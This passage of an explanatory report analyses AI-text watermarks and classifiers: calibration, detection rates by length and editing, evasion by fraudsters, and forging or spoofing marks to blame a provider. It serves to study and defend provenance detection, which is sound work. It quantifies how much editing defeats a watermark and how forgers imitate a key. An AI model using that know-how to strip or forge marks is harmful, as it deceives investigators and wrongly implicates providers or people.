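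*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the limit is too pessimistic because it considers only one sample at a time. If several independent samples come from the same source, the distance between human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is 0.1 for one sentence, about 0.68 for 100 independent sentences, and about 0.98 for 500, which is enough to catch 98% of machine texts with fewer than 1% false positives.

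Both sides are right about different situations. A single email of ten sentences gives a detector little evidence to combine, and the sentences are not independent because they share one author's habits. The reply is more useful to an investigator who has hundreds of emails and good reason to think they share a source. It does not help if the distance between the two distributions is exactly zero, because more samples cannot distinguish identical distributions.

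A watermark would still work if a model imitated people so well that its texts had exactly the same distribution as theirs. No classifier could then do better than guessing, but the holder of the watermark's key could still check whether the words depend on the key, as they do only in watermarked text. In terms of the formula, the key-holder compares pairs of texts and keys instead of texts alone, and the distance between the two kinds of pairs can be close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues also note that the bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model. The advantage lasts as long as the text keeps enough of the model's original word choices.

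### What calibration can guarantee

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to detectors in three steps.

1. Collect $n$ human texts and compute the detector's score for each, with higher scores for texts that look more machine-like.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
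3. Flag a new text only if it scores above the threshold.

With 5,000 human texts and a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, the threshold is the 4,951st lowest score, which leaves 49 higher ones. If a new human text comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is 50 in 5,001, just under 1%. This is the ranking method proposed for SynthID-Image, restated as a threshold.

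Even when the human texts come from the right population, a guarantee of this kind has two limits. With $\alpha$ at one in 100,000, the rule can't flag anything unless the developers have at least 99,999 human texts. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples they might have drawn. If they had exactly 99,999 texts and set the threshold at the highest score, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeded one in 100,000 would still be about 37%. To reduce this chance to 5%, they would need about 300,000 representative human texts, which is also the number the $3/n$ rule gives.

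A single threshold can produce more errors on some kinds of text than on others. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tend to get higher scores, so a single threshold misses many short machine-written texts. They divide the calibration texts by length and compute a separate threshold for each range. An operator could do the same for languages, genres or groups of writers, but each group needs its own sample. Certifying an error rate of one in 100,000 separately for 20 groups would take about six million documents. The operator must also know which group a new text belongs to, and cannot determine a writer's first language from an email.

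Separate thresholds can't remove the floor for groups whose writing resembles machine text, either. They can hold such a group's false-positive rate at 1%, but if the distance between its writing and machine text is 0.3, the detector will catch at most 31% of the machine text it checks at that threshold. Training has helped some groups more than others. *Amplifying, Not Learning* reports that classifiers designed for fairness and built on RoBERTa or a similar model learned not to over-flag non-native writers, but every model tried still over-flagged formal essays by native speakers.

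All of this depends on the monitored text resembling the calibration text. Zhu and colleagues draw both from the same dataset, which ensures the resemblance, and their false-positive rates stay within the limits. The resemblance was also fairly close in Ozaman's study, where predictability detectors calibrated on Kazakh text for a 1% rate flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages from the same sources. Visokay and colleagues applied a threshold set on benchmark text to web pages, which did not resemble it, and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 28.5% on bilingual pages. Calibrating on more benchmark text would not have prevented this, because it would only have made the estimate of the benchmark rate more precise.

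A bank screening business emails for machine-written fraud would therefore need about 300,000 human-written emails like the ones it receives, in the same languages and with the same templates, to certify a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. If it used archived emails from before ChatGPT, it could be confident that people wrote them, but they would now be at least four years old. Emails from 2026 would be more representative, but the bank has no reliable way to tell which ones people wrote.

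## Which texts are missed: short, predictable, edited and unmarked

Even if the bank could certify a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it would not know how many machine-written emails its detector misses. With a watermark, the share missed depends on how long the text is, how many plausible choices the model had for each word, and how many of its words remain after editing.

### Signal, noise and length

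As in a picture, the signal of a text watermark grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, and the random variation only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the mark raises the average token score by $\delta$ standard deviations, a marked text therefore has an average score of $z = \delta\sqrt{n}$. With the normal approximation, the share of marked texts that score above a threshold $T$ is

$$D \approx \Phi(\delta\sqrt{n} - T)$$

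According to a figure published by OpenAI and reported by Rijo, OpenAI's detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology at a target false-positive rate of 1%. That corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.22$. The table gives rough detection rates, calculated from this value, for other lengths and for a much stricter threshold.

| Tokens | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at one in a million |
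|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 47% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 80% | 6% |
| 400 | 98% | 39% |
| 800 | over 99% | 94% |

Fifty tokens is about 38 words, the length of a long text message. The detector would miss three quarters of such messages at the lax threshold and nearly all at the strict one.

The calculation is too optimistic for longer texts. It predicts 98% detection at 400 tokens, but OpenAI's figure is about 95%. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and found the mark in 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens, also at a false-positive rate of 1%. From that result, the formula predicts 72% at 400 tokens, but they measured 56% on one model and 59% on the other. A likely reason is that some passages are more predictable than others. If the first 200 tokens of an answer are too predictable to carry much of a mark, the next 200 probably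 are too, so doubling the length does little to help detect the hardest answers.

Turning the formula around gives the length needed for a chosen detection rate:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{T + z_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $z_D$ is 1.28 for a detection rate of 90%. With OpenAI's psychology text, detecting 90% of passages takes about 260 tokens per passage at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 730 at a rate of one in a million.

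### Predictable wording

The average shift $\delta$ includes tokens that carry no mark because only one continuation was possible. Suppose the model can choose between continuations at only a quarter of its steps. The average shift is then a quarter of what it would be if the model could choose at every step, and because $\delta$ is squared in the formula, the text has to be 16 times as long. If the detector could identify and exclude the predictable tokens, four times the length would be enough, since that would supply the same number of informative tokens. This is why the detectors for TextSeal and Keyrings give predictable tokens less weight, although they can only estimate which ones those are.

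Watermarks are especially hard to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues had the same two models solve 364 programming problems ten times each, both with and without the watermark, starting from the same random seed. The AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, close to guessing, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. In 25% to 31% of the programs, the watermark did not change a single character. The programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of those from one model reaching 200 tokens.

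Mathematics has the same difficulty. OpenAI describes its detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower" than for psychology, though Rijo found no percentages in the text of its announcement. A fraudulent payment request is less rigid than a program, but its account number, invoice reference and stock phrases allow little variation in wording, and the rest may be only two or three sentences.

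A provider might not mark such passages at all. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to switch the watermark off where the wording is highly predictable, because watermarking can introduce errors there and detection barely works anyway. No provider has disclosed whether it does this, or for what share of its output. So if a detector finds no watermark in a table of figures, an outsider can't tell whether the mark was too weak to detect or never there.

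### Edited text

If a person replaces half of a marked passage with their own paragraphs, the average shift halves because the new tokens are independent of the key. The detector then needs four times as many tokens to be equally reliable. In the psychology example, 90% detection at a 1% false-positive rate requires about 1,040 tokens instead of 260.

Scattered changes do more damage, because the tokens that the key favors at each step depend on the preceding tokens. If the scheme uses three preceding tokens, a token's score keeps its signal only if that token and the three before it all survive. When half of all tokens change at random places, only one position in 16 keeps its signal, and the text length required for detection grows by a factor of 256, to about 66,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

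OpenAI's editing test seems to reflect this. 樊 reports that the detector found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token texts, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after they replaced 25%. The normal approximation would predict 85% and 68% for the edited texts if each replacement spoiled only its own score. If each also spoiled the next two scores, the prediction would be 65% and 23%, much closer to the reported figures. Light copy-editing of a long text leaves enough of the mark to find, but at this length and threshold the detector misses most texts in which every fourth word is new.

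A better detector might recover some of these texts, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out the limits of such improvement for textGrain. They assume that each token keeps its link to the key with some probability, and otherwise scores as if a person had written it. They measure the language model's freedom by the total probability it gives to all words except the most likely one. They then ask when detection becomes impossible as the text grows longer while both this freedom and the share of tokens still linked to the key shrink.

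Detection in long texts depends on the share of marked tokens that survive, multiplied by the freedom the model had in choosing tokens. If this product shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows, OpenAI's sum of token scores eventually separates marked from unmarked text. If it shrinks faster, no test of the scores can do appreciably better than guessing. The limit is $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the signal grows with $n$ and the noise with $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 tokens, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1%, which is also the product for a text that keeps 10% of its marked tokens and left the model 10% freedom. The theorem concerns rates of growth, so it doesn't establish whether that particular text is detectable, but it does imply that a text 100 times as long can tolerate a product ten times smaller.

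The corresponding condition for Gumbel-max compares the square of the surviving share times the freedom with $1/n$. If the freedom stays constant, the two conditions are the same, so TextGrain is at a disadvantage only in text that becomes increasingly predictable, whether or not anyone edits it.

The sum detector can still be improved on above the limit. When a fixed share of the tokens survives editing, its miss rate falls exponentially as texts get longer, but not as fast as possible. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that achieves the fastest possible decline using the same token scores, and it requires no information about how much the text was edited.

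### Why the published rates can't be ranked

The table puts the main results for unedited text side by side. The bracketed figures are from tests with speculative decoding.

| Tested by | Watermark | Tokens | False-positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on psychology text | textGrain | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| OpenAI, on psychology text | textGrain | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 | 1% | 39% |
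| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| Mistral | Keyrings | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 | 0.1% | 89% (50%) |
| Sander and colleagues | textGrain | 200 | 0.1% | 89% (67%) |
| Sander and colleagues | TextSeal2 | 200 | 0.1% | 91% (89%) |

The table is not a reliable basis for ranking Mistral and Meta above the rest, because two groups got very different results for the same watermark, SynthID-Text. At 200 tokens, one group detected 39% of texts and the other 89%, although the second group's threshold allowed only a tenth as many false positives. By the normal approximation, the second group would have detected about 98% at the laxer threshold.

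Both tests used a method with the same name, but much else differed. Nemecek and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and scored each text by the plain average of its keyed bits, not with the trained detector that Google also released. Sander and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5-9B and sampled from nearly its full range of likely words, which leaves more entropy for a watermark. They also set every watermark to a strength that left the same variety among repeated answers, whereas a provider might choose a weaker or stronger setting. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the two papers aren't enough to determine how much each one matters.

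Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. In Meta's test without speculative decoding, the three watermarks in the table are practically level, given margins of error of two to four percentage points. With speculative decoding, SynthID-Text falls to 50%. TextGrain falls to 67%, or to 84% with the procedure its developers recommend. That procedure accepts about 5% fewer tokens per round, which slows the model down. The method a provider uses to speed up its model can therefore affect detection more than the choice of watermark, and users can't see which method it uses.

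Each developer's own comparison favours its own method. OpenAI's announcement, as Rijo quotes it, says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, without giving figures. Mistral ranks Keyrings above SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 when all four reduce variety by the same amount, including on Qwen3.5-9B, the model in Meta's table. Developers naturally test under the conditions they designed for, so this can happen without any cheating. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed protocol for text lengths, edits or false-positive rates, so for now a rate like "91–95%" describes only one detector on one kind of text.

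### What classifiers catch instead

A trained classifier can still detect text after the model's original words have been changed, as long as the style looks machine-made. On undisguised text, the best classifiers, such as Pangram, can be more sensitive than a watermark test. The advantages of a watermark over these classifiers are a calculable false-positive rate and a link to one provider.

In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) compared both kinds of tool on the same texts. They had Gemma-7B answer several thousand prompts with and without various watermarks, took human answers to the same prompts, and cut each text to 100 tokens. The Gumbel-max watermark test classified 90.4% of the texts correctly. Binoculars, which measures predictability, reached 93.1%, and a RoBERTa classifier they had trained to recognise Gemma's writing reached 86.0%.

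These figures are accuracies, each the average of the share of machine texts flagged and the share of human texts passed. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, so a result of 90% may come with a false-positive rate of 10% and can't be compared with the 80% or 95% in the table above.

Nearly all the tools did much worse on shorter texts. RoBERTa was the exception, probably because its training set included a copy of each example cut to half its length. RoBERTa was also about equally accurate on predictable and unpredictable answers. The watermark test, however, was about ten percentage points less accurate on the most predictable fifth of prompts than on the least predictable fifth. A classifier can therefore help with short and predictable messages if its developers trained it on such messages and measured its false-positive rate on them.

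Rewriting makes both watermarks and classifiers less reliable, but it affects watermarks more. In Bahri and Wieting's study, the watermark tests were close to guessing after another language model had reworded the texts, while the classifiers were still right about 70–80% of the time. That accuracy is useful for estimating how much text comes from machines, but it is far too low for accusing anyone, since even at 80% the false positive and false negative rates average 20%.

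The gap is widest for text that was never watermarked. If an open-weight model runs without a watermark, a key test flags its output exactly as often as human writing, so a 1% false-positive threshold catches only 1% of that output. Longer texts or a better scoring formula will not raise that figure. A classifier can still work on open-weight models, which Bahri and Wieting's study used, but it must have been trained on text similar to the new model's output.

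Developers of open-weight models can try to build the mark into the model's parameters, so that it doesn't depend on software the user controls. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) presents such a scheme and a proof that the mark can't be removed without degrading the text. In experiments on two small models, the strongest attack tried had to reduce the text's quality score to zero out of 100 before the detection rate fell to 50%. The proof assumes that the attacker can't produce equally good text independently, for example by training their own model. In practice they don't need to train one, because good unmarked models are already on people's hard disks, and marking later releases doesn't affect those copies.

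Companies that have a watermark also produce unmarked text. Rijo reports that outside the European Union, OpenAI leaves its watermark off unless a business customer switches it on. A detection rate of 80% for marked passages therefore does not measure the share of all OpenAI text that the detector would find.

### Using both signals

Since the two tools miss different texts, an operator can run both. Bahri and Wieting tried several ways of combining them. The simplest is a cascade, which runs the watermark test first, attributes the text to the model if the score is high enough, and otherwise uses the classifier's result. For the stronger watermarks, about 20–40% of the texts never needed the classifier, which takes much more computing time than checking a key.

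Logistic regression worked better still. It learns from examples how much weight to give each score and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Together, the Gumbel-max test and RoBERTa were 98.3% accurate, compared with 90.4% and 86.0% separately. On the 20% of prompts with the least entropy, adding RoBERTa to the watermark test raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. Alone, Binoculars was more accurate than RoBERTa, but it added less to the combination. In a classifier used alongside a watermark, accuracy on weakly watermarked text matters more than average accuracy.

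On rewritten text, the combination relied almost entirely on the classifier, and the gains were mostly minimal. One version with RoBERTa gained eight percentage points, but the researchers had fitted it to texts reworded in the same way as those in the test. An operator would have to guess how people will rewrite their texts.

A combined detector also loses some of a watermark's advantages. Suppose a cascade flags a text if either the watermark test, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or the classifier, with a rate of 1%, gives a high score. The combined rate can be as high as 1.1%, and almost all of it comes from the classifier, whose rate nobody can calculate in advance. A flag also does not necessarily identify a provider, because a general-purpose classifier does not distinguish between them. An operator who combines the two should therefore record which one caused the flag, and should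 not report a text to a provider as its own on the classifier's evidence alone.

### People who expect to be checked

All the detection rates so far come from texts that researchers generated and, in some tests, altered in a fixed way. Some people who commit fraud expect checks and choose an unmarked model or rewrite the output, so the average detection rate overstates the rate for fraudulent texts.

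In a hypothetical example using OpenAI's rates for 400-token texts, the detector flags 92% of texts with the watermark intact and 17% of those that have been heavily edited. It flags 1% of texts from unmarked models, which is its false-positive rate.

| Group | Marked, unedited | Marked, heavily edited | Unmarked | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 70% | 10% | 20% | 66% |
| Fraudsters, half of whom avoid the mark | 20% | 30% | 50% | 24% |
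| Fraudsters, nearly all of whom avoid it | 5% | 5% | 90% | 6% |

If fraudsters wrote one text in a hundred, the average detection rate across all users would be about 66% whichever of the two lower rows described the fraudsters. A provider that measured detection on a random sample of its users' text would therefore not notice the difference. The rate may also fall over time, because anyone who loses an account after a positive test has a reason to change their methods.

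Willison (2024) argued against watermarking when OpenAI was still holding back its first text watermark. Several companies offered capable models, he reasoned, so a determined cheat could pick one without a watermark, while a company that added one would lose customers. He cited an April 2023 OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Watermarks can therefore drive people away, but those people don't necessarily have anything to hide. Honest users may fear a false accusation, which 69% of those surveyed expected from technology for detecting cheating. The commercial argument is also weaker now that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text in at least some products, but a determined cheat can still choose a model without a watermark.

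The usual reply is that many people do not bother to evade detection. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages wants them to be cheap and convincing, and the most convenient tool may be a popular chatbot that marks its text by default. Switching to another model or rewriting every message takes time and can make the text worse, and most recipients never run a detector. People who do try to remove a watermark may fail. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. OpenAI also restricts its detector to approved researchers and organisations, so most people can't check whether an edited text still carries the mark.

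This reply is plausible, but it assumes something about how much effort fraudsters make, which the detection tests above do not measure. That effort probably differs between a student scammer with a free account and a state-funded disinformation team. Even in the middle row of the table, a watermark has some use, since finding a quarter of the fraudulent texts may be enough to discover a scheme that nobody had noticed.

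Negative results lose most of their value when the detection rate falls. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 92%, a negative result divides the odds that a suspicious text came from a machine by about 12. With a detection rate of 24%, it lowers those odds by less than a quarter. At 6%, the reduction is about a twentieth, so an investigator who finds no mark has learned almost nothing.

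## Genuine marks that mislead: model-edited, quoted and forged text

A watermark can also mislead an investigator even when the detector works perfectly. The false-positive rate measures only how often the detector flags text written independently of the key. If Claude translated a letter, or a reporter quoted one of its answers, the wording depends on the key and the detector flags it correctly. Someone may then wrongly conclude that a machine made up the letter or wrote the article. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent this mistake, because even a p-value of one in a billion is strong evidence only that the mark is there, not of how it got there.

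Anthropic states that a mark shows only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point" and cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The European Commission (2026) similarly states in its guidelines on the EU's marking rules that marking concerns how a text came about, not who created it, and that a mark should not influence a decision on whether the content is illegal.

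### A letter that Claude translated

Suppose the honest supplier wrote his letter in Turkish and Claude then translated it. The detector correctly reports a strong mark, but the supplier decided what the letter says, and the new bank account is his. His Turkish draft, with its save date, would support his account of how he wrote the letter.

If he had written in English and asked Claude to correct only the grammar, the text would carry hardly any mark. The table gives rough detection rates for a 400-token letter at a false-positive rate of 1%, using the signal strength that fits OpenAI's figure for 200-token psychology passages.

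| Share of the words that the model chose | Letters flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 98% |

Even the 2% is probably too high for corrections, since grammar seldom leaves a model much choice. Axios's warning about press releases that Claude only cleaned up therefore applies more to translations and thorough rewrites than to light corrections.

The European Commission exempts translations and minor polishing from the EU's marking duty, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Anthropic marks translations anyway. A watermark cannot reflect this legal distinction, because its strength depends on how many words the model chose, not on whether the meaning changed. For example, a faithful translation carries a full mark, but a model that inserts "not" into a contract leaves almost no trace of the watermark even though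 it reverses the meaning.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, knows of no method that can tell whether a model improved an essay's style or wrote the essay. He points out that computer science conferences have had to make this distinction for their own papers. They generally tolerate help with wording and favour disclosure when the ideas came from a model, but they leave the decision on misuse to editors because they have no way to measure it.

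### An article that quotes a chatbot

A reporter writes 800 tokens about a scam and quotes 200 tokens of a chatbot's message. Because the quotation is a fifth of the article, a test of the whole article would find the mark only about 18% of the time, by the same calculation. A detector that searches for marked passages, such as TextSeal's, is more likely to find it. If the detector reports only that it found a watermark, a reader may conclude that the newspaper prints machine-written articles.

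The location of the mark is the best evidence here. An investigator can test the quotation and the rest of the article separately. If the reporter's account is true, only the quotation should score high. A low score for the rest would not prove that the reporter wrote it.

A customer who forwards a marked scam email to her bank forwards the mark too, so a bank that automatically blocked marked messages would block its customers' reports along with the scams. Similarly, a search for marked posts in a disinformation campaign will also return posts by fact-checkers who reproduced the originals to refute them.

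### Marked text that someone alters

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for a 400-token leaflet about a medicine, changes the maximum dose from four tablets to fourteen, and publishes it as the chatbot's advice. If the watermark scores each token using the three before it, the change affects at most four of the 400 scores. The detector still finds a watermark almost as strong as before, and the model did write everything except the number that makes the leaflet dangerous.

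The detector can't identify the altered word, either. In a green-list scheme with half the vocabulary green, a word the model didn't write is still green half the time, and some of the model's own words are red.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) discuss the forging of text by editing genuine watermarked output as "piggyback spoofing" in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. They note that the attacker needs a suitable original from the model for every text, which makes the method costly and unsuitable for subjects the model refuses to write about. They also question where editing ends and forgery begins, since developers want watermarks to survive ordinary edits.

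An investigator needs the original to expose the change. A provider could keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for similar passages. A stored leaflet that differed only in the dose would be strong evidence of tampering. But Puccetti warns that storing every output would conflict with users' right to erasure under European data protection law.

Signed metadata would also reveal the change. The provider attaches a short code computed from the exact text, together with a digital signature that only the provider can produce but anyone can check. If one character of the text changes, the code no longer matches. But the metadata is attached to a file, so text copied from the file into an email or a social media post will usually have no signature to check. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore accepts a watermark alone for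 free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

### A mark forged to blame a provider

A forger without the key can also produce marked text that the provider's model never wrote. The forger collects many marked answers, learns from them which word choices the key tends to favour, and has another model write with those preferences. The detector then reports a watermark, possibly with a very low p-value, and the provider gets the blame.

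Gloaguen and colleagues warn that forgery could damage the provider's reputation, and that people might deny responsibility for marked text by claiming it was forged. If each customer has a separate mark, a forger could incriminate a particular customer. The strict thresholds that protect customers from accidental matches do not protect them from forgery.

One test is designed to distinguish forged marks from genuine ones. Its null hypothesis is that the provider's software produced the mark with the key, so a low p-value is evidence of forgery.

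The test relies on gaps in the forger's knowledge. Forgers can learn the colours of words in common sequences, which they have seen many times, but must guess at rare ones. In forged text, green words should therefore be more frequent in common sequences. The provider checks this in four steps:

1. Use the key to find the colour of each token in the suspicious text.
2. Look up how often the token and the few before it occur together in a large collection of web text. This collection stands in for the forger's own, which the provider has never seen.
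3. Calculate the correlation $S$ between colour and frequency, using ranks so that a few extreme values don't dominate.
4. Have the provider's own model continue from the opening of the suspicious text, and calculate the same correlation $S'$ for the new text.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because colour and frequency are related in genuine text as well. Common phrases leave the model little choice, so the watermark has less effect there. For a suspicious text of $T$ tokens, of which the first $c$ serve as the opening, the test statistic is

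$$Z = \frac{S - S'}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{T-c} + \dfrac{1}{T}}}$$

apart from a small correction for the use of ranks. If the mark is genuine, $Z$ has approximately a standard normal distribution. A high value suggests forgery.

The next table gives the share of forged texts that the test detected when it was set to mislabel 1% of genuine texts as forged. The ranges cover two methods of forgery and several settings of the green-list watermark.

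| Tokens | Forged texts caught |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

Hardly any fraudulent email is 3,000 tokens long, but a provider can join several texts from the same source, as the researchers did in these experiments, and fifteen emails of 200 tokens would be enough. The test is weak on single texts, and in a smaller experiment with 200 tokens it caught between 3% and 25% of forgeries. Even at 500 tokens, if the test catches only 16% of forgeries, passing it lowers the odds that a text is forged by only about 15%. At 3,000 tokens and a catch rate of 91%, passing divides those odds by about 11.

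Collecting more marked text doesn't help the forger much. In one experiment, at 1,000 tokens and a stricter error rate of 0.1%, a ninefold increase reduced the share of forgeries caught from 94% to 87%. However, the researchers expect that a forger who adaptively learns which tokens the key favors might avoid leaving this pattern, and they don't guarantee that the test would catch such a forger. The test is also useless if the key has leaked, because the forger then has no gaps in their knowledge of it.

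Most of the experiments used green-list watermarks on models with around seven billion parameters. An adapted version of the test detected about 90% of forged Gumbel-max texts at 500 tokens, but it also labelled about 2% of genuine texts as forged, instead of the intended 1%. The experiments did not include SynthID-Text, the basis for Claude's watermark, so these rates may not apply to Claude.

The test is unlikely to wrongly flag honestly edited text. Its error rate stayed within the limit when the researchers inserted human writing into marked texts, up to a fifth of the total, or had another model paraphrase them. But the test would also miss the altered medicine leaflet, because the leaflet's mark is genuine too.

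### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

According to Gloaguen and colleagues, a watermark that uses more preceding words to choose each token is harder to forge but easier to destroy by editing. Puccetti finds the same trade-off across the field. Marks that survive editing also remain in text that someone has altered to say something harmful. Nobody can forge signed metadata without the provider's private key, but any change to the text invalidates it, and it is easy to remove.

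Using both a watermark and signed metadata does not fully solve the problem. Someone can strip the metadata and alter the text while leaving the watermark in place. The missing signature would not prove tampering, because honest users also lose it when they copy and paste.

*Two Halves Make a Whole* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this conflict for watermarks that anyone can check. Suppose a provider promises that its mark will survive any five word changes, and that nobody else can produce a marked text that differs by five or more words from everything its model has written. If someone changes five words of the leaflet, the detector must find the mark to keep the first promise and miss it to keep the second. No detector that answers only yes or no can do both. The provider could limit the second promise to differences of more than a hundred words, but then the altered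 leaflet would still count as the model's own.

Fan and colleagues propose putting two marks in the same text, a durable one that survives edits and a fragile one that doesn't. They built this on a small model, OPT-2.7B, and report only a marginal loss of quality. If a detector finds both marks, the wording is probably close to what the model wrote. If it finds only the durable one, someone has changed the text or forged that mark. An investigator still has to find out whether the change was harmful, since correcting a few typing errors could also remove the fragile mark.

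Their work builds on publicly checkable watermarks, which hide a digital signature in the wording. In a scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, the software generates candidate passages until it finds one whose words encode the required part of the signature. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. A journalist could then verify a text without asking the provider, and access to the detector would not help anyone forge the mark. As long as the private key stays secret, a valid signature would be strong evidence that the provider's model produced the signed passage.

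However, Puccetti reports that publicly checkable watermarks, such as this signature, are less robust than secret-key ones such as the green-list scheme. A valid signature also would not establish who the author was. The supplier's translated letter would carry one, and so might a long enough quotation in a newspaper.

### What a classifier makes of polished prose

A trained classifier doesn't check for a watermark, so forging one can't make the classifier implicate a particular provider. If a forger has an open-weight model write a text with an imitation of Claude's watermark, a classifier that flags the text as machine-written is correct, but the watermark test attributes it to the wrong company. Someone could trigger a classifier by deliberately writing like a chatbot, but that would not implicate any one provider.

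Classifiers have more trouble with text that a person wrote and a model polished. When a model rewrites a letter to sound more professional, it may replace the writer's phrases with ones it uses often, and the classifier responds to that style even if every fact and request came from the writer. Developers can estimate how a watermark's score grows with the share of words the model chose, but they have no such formula for a classifier, and a few characteristic phrases may affect its score disproportionately.

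Jabarian and Imas found low false-positive rates for the best commercial detectors, but no chatbot had polished the human passages they tested. Their rates therefore don't indicate how often a detector would flag a letter that its author had polished with Claude. Such a flag is correct as a sign that a model chose much of the wording, but misleading as evidence that the contents didn't come from the writer.

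The writer's drafts can help answer the second question, whichever tool flagged the text. A provider that finds its own watermark may have a record of what the writer submitted and what the model changed. A company that only sells a classifier has no such record, so the writer has to produce the evidence.

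## From error rates to wrong accusations: base rates and costs

The number of people a detector wrongly accuses depends on its false-positive rate, the number of texts it checks, and the share of those texts that carry the watermark. Suppose a platform handles 10 million messages a day. One provider's watermarked model wrote 100,000 of them, of which 500 are fraudulent. People and unwatermarked models wrote the other 9.9 million. The platform runs the provider's detector on every message.

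### Flags on an ordinary day

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 99,000 of the 9.9 million unmarked messages. If its detection rate is 80%, it correctly flags 80,000 of the marked messages. More than half of the day's 179,000 flags are therefore wrong.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the property tested for. With a base rate $\pi$, a detection rate $D$ and a false-positive rate $F$, it is

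$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

which here gives $0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099)$, or 45%. The same relation is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{D}{F}$$

Before the test, the odds that a message carries the mark are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by $D/F = 80$, which makes them 80 to 99.

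If the platform raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is one in 100,000, and it still finds 50% of the marked messages, the detector flags 50,000 messages correctly and 99 wrongly, for a precision of 99.8%. A 50% detection rate is generous. At the signal strength that fits OpenAI's results on psychology text, a message would need about 360 tokens to reach that rate, and at 200 tokens the rate would be about 14%. Even then, precision would be 99.3%, with about 14,000 correct flags and 99 wrong ones.

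The base rate matters much more. The table shows the precision of both settings for different shares of messages written by the marked model.

| Share of messages with the mark | 1% false positives, 80% detected | One in 100,000, 50% detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 83% |

A popular chatbot's mark may be in the upper rows on some platforms, but a small company's mark will usually be near the bottom. Flags for the small company's mark are therefore less likely to be correct, even if the detector's error rates are the same.

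### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, or one minus the precision. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked messages that are flagged. A 1% false-positive rate does not mean that a flag is 99% certain to be right. At the platform's lax threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%, but the false discovery rate is 55%. At the strict threshold, the two rates are 0.001% and 0.2%.

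With a calibrated watermark, the platform can estimate its false discovery rate without knowing the base rate. At a p-value threshold of one in 100,000, it should expect at most 100 false flags among 10 million messages. If the detector flags 50,099 messages, at most about 0.2% of those flags are wrong. The platform can also set a limit, such as 1%, and pick the most lenient threshold that keeps the expected number of false flags below that share of all flags. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It requires correct p-values, so it works with a trained classifier only if the p-values are measured on human texts like those on the platform.

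The false discovery rate averages over strong and weak flags. At the lax threshold, 45% of flagged messages carry the watermark, but under the normal approximation only about 10% of those that just reach the threshold do. So when someone disputes a flag, the score of their own message is better evidence than the average for all flags.

### Most marked messages are harmless

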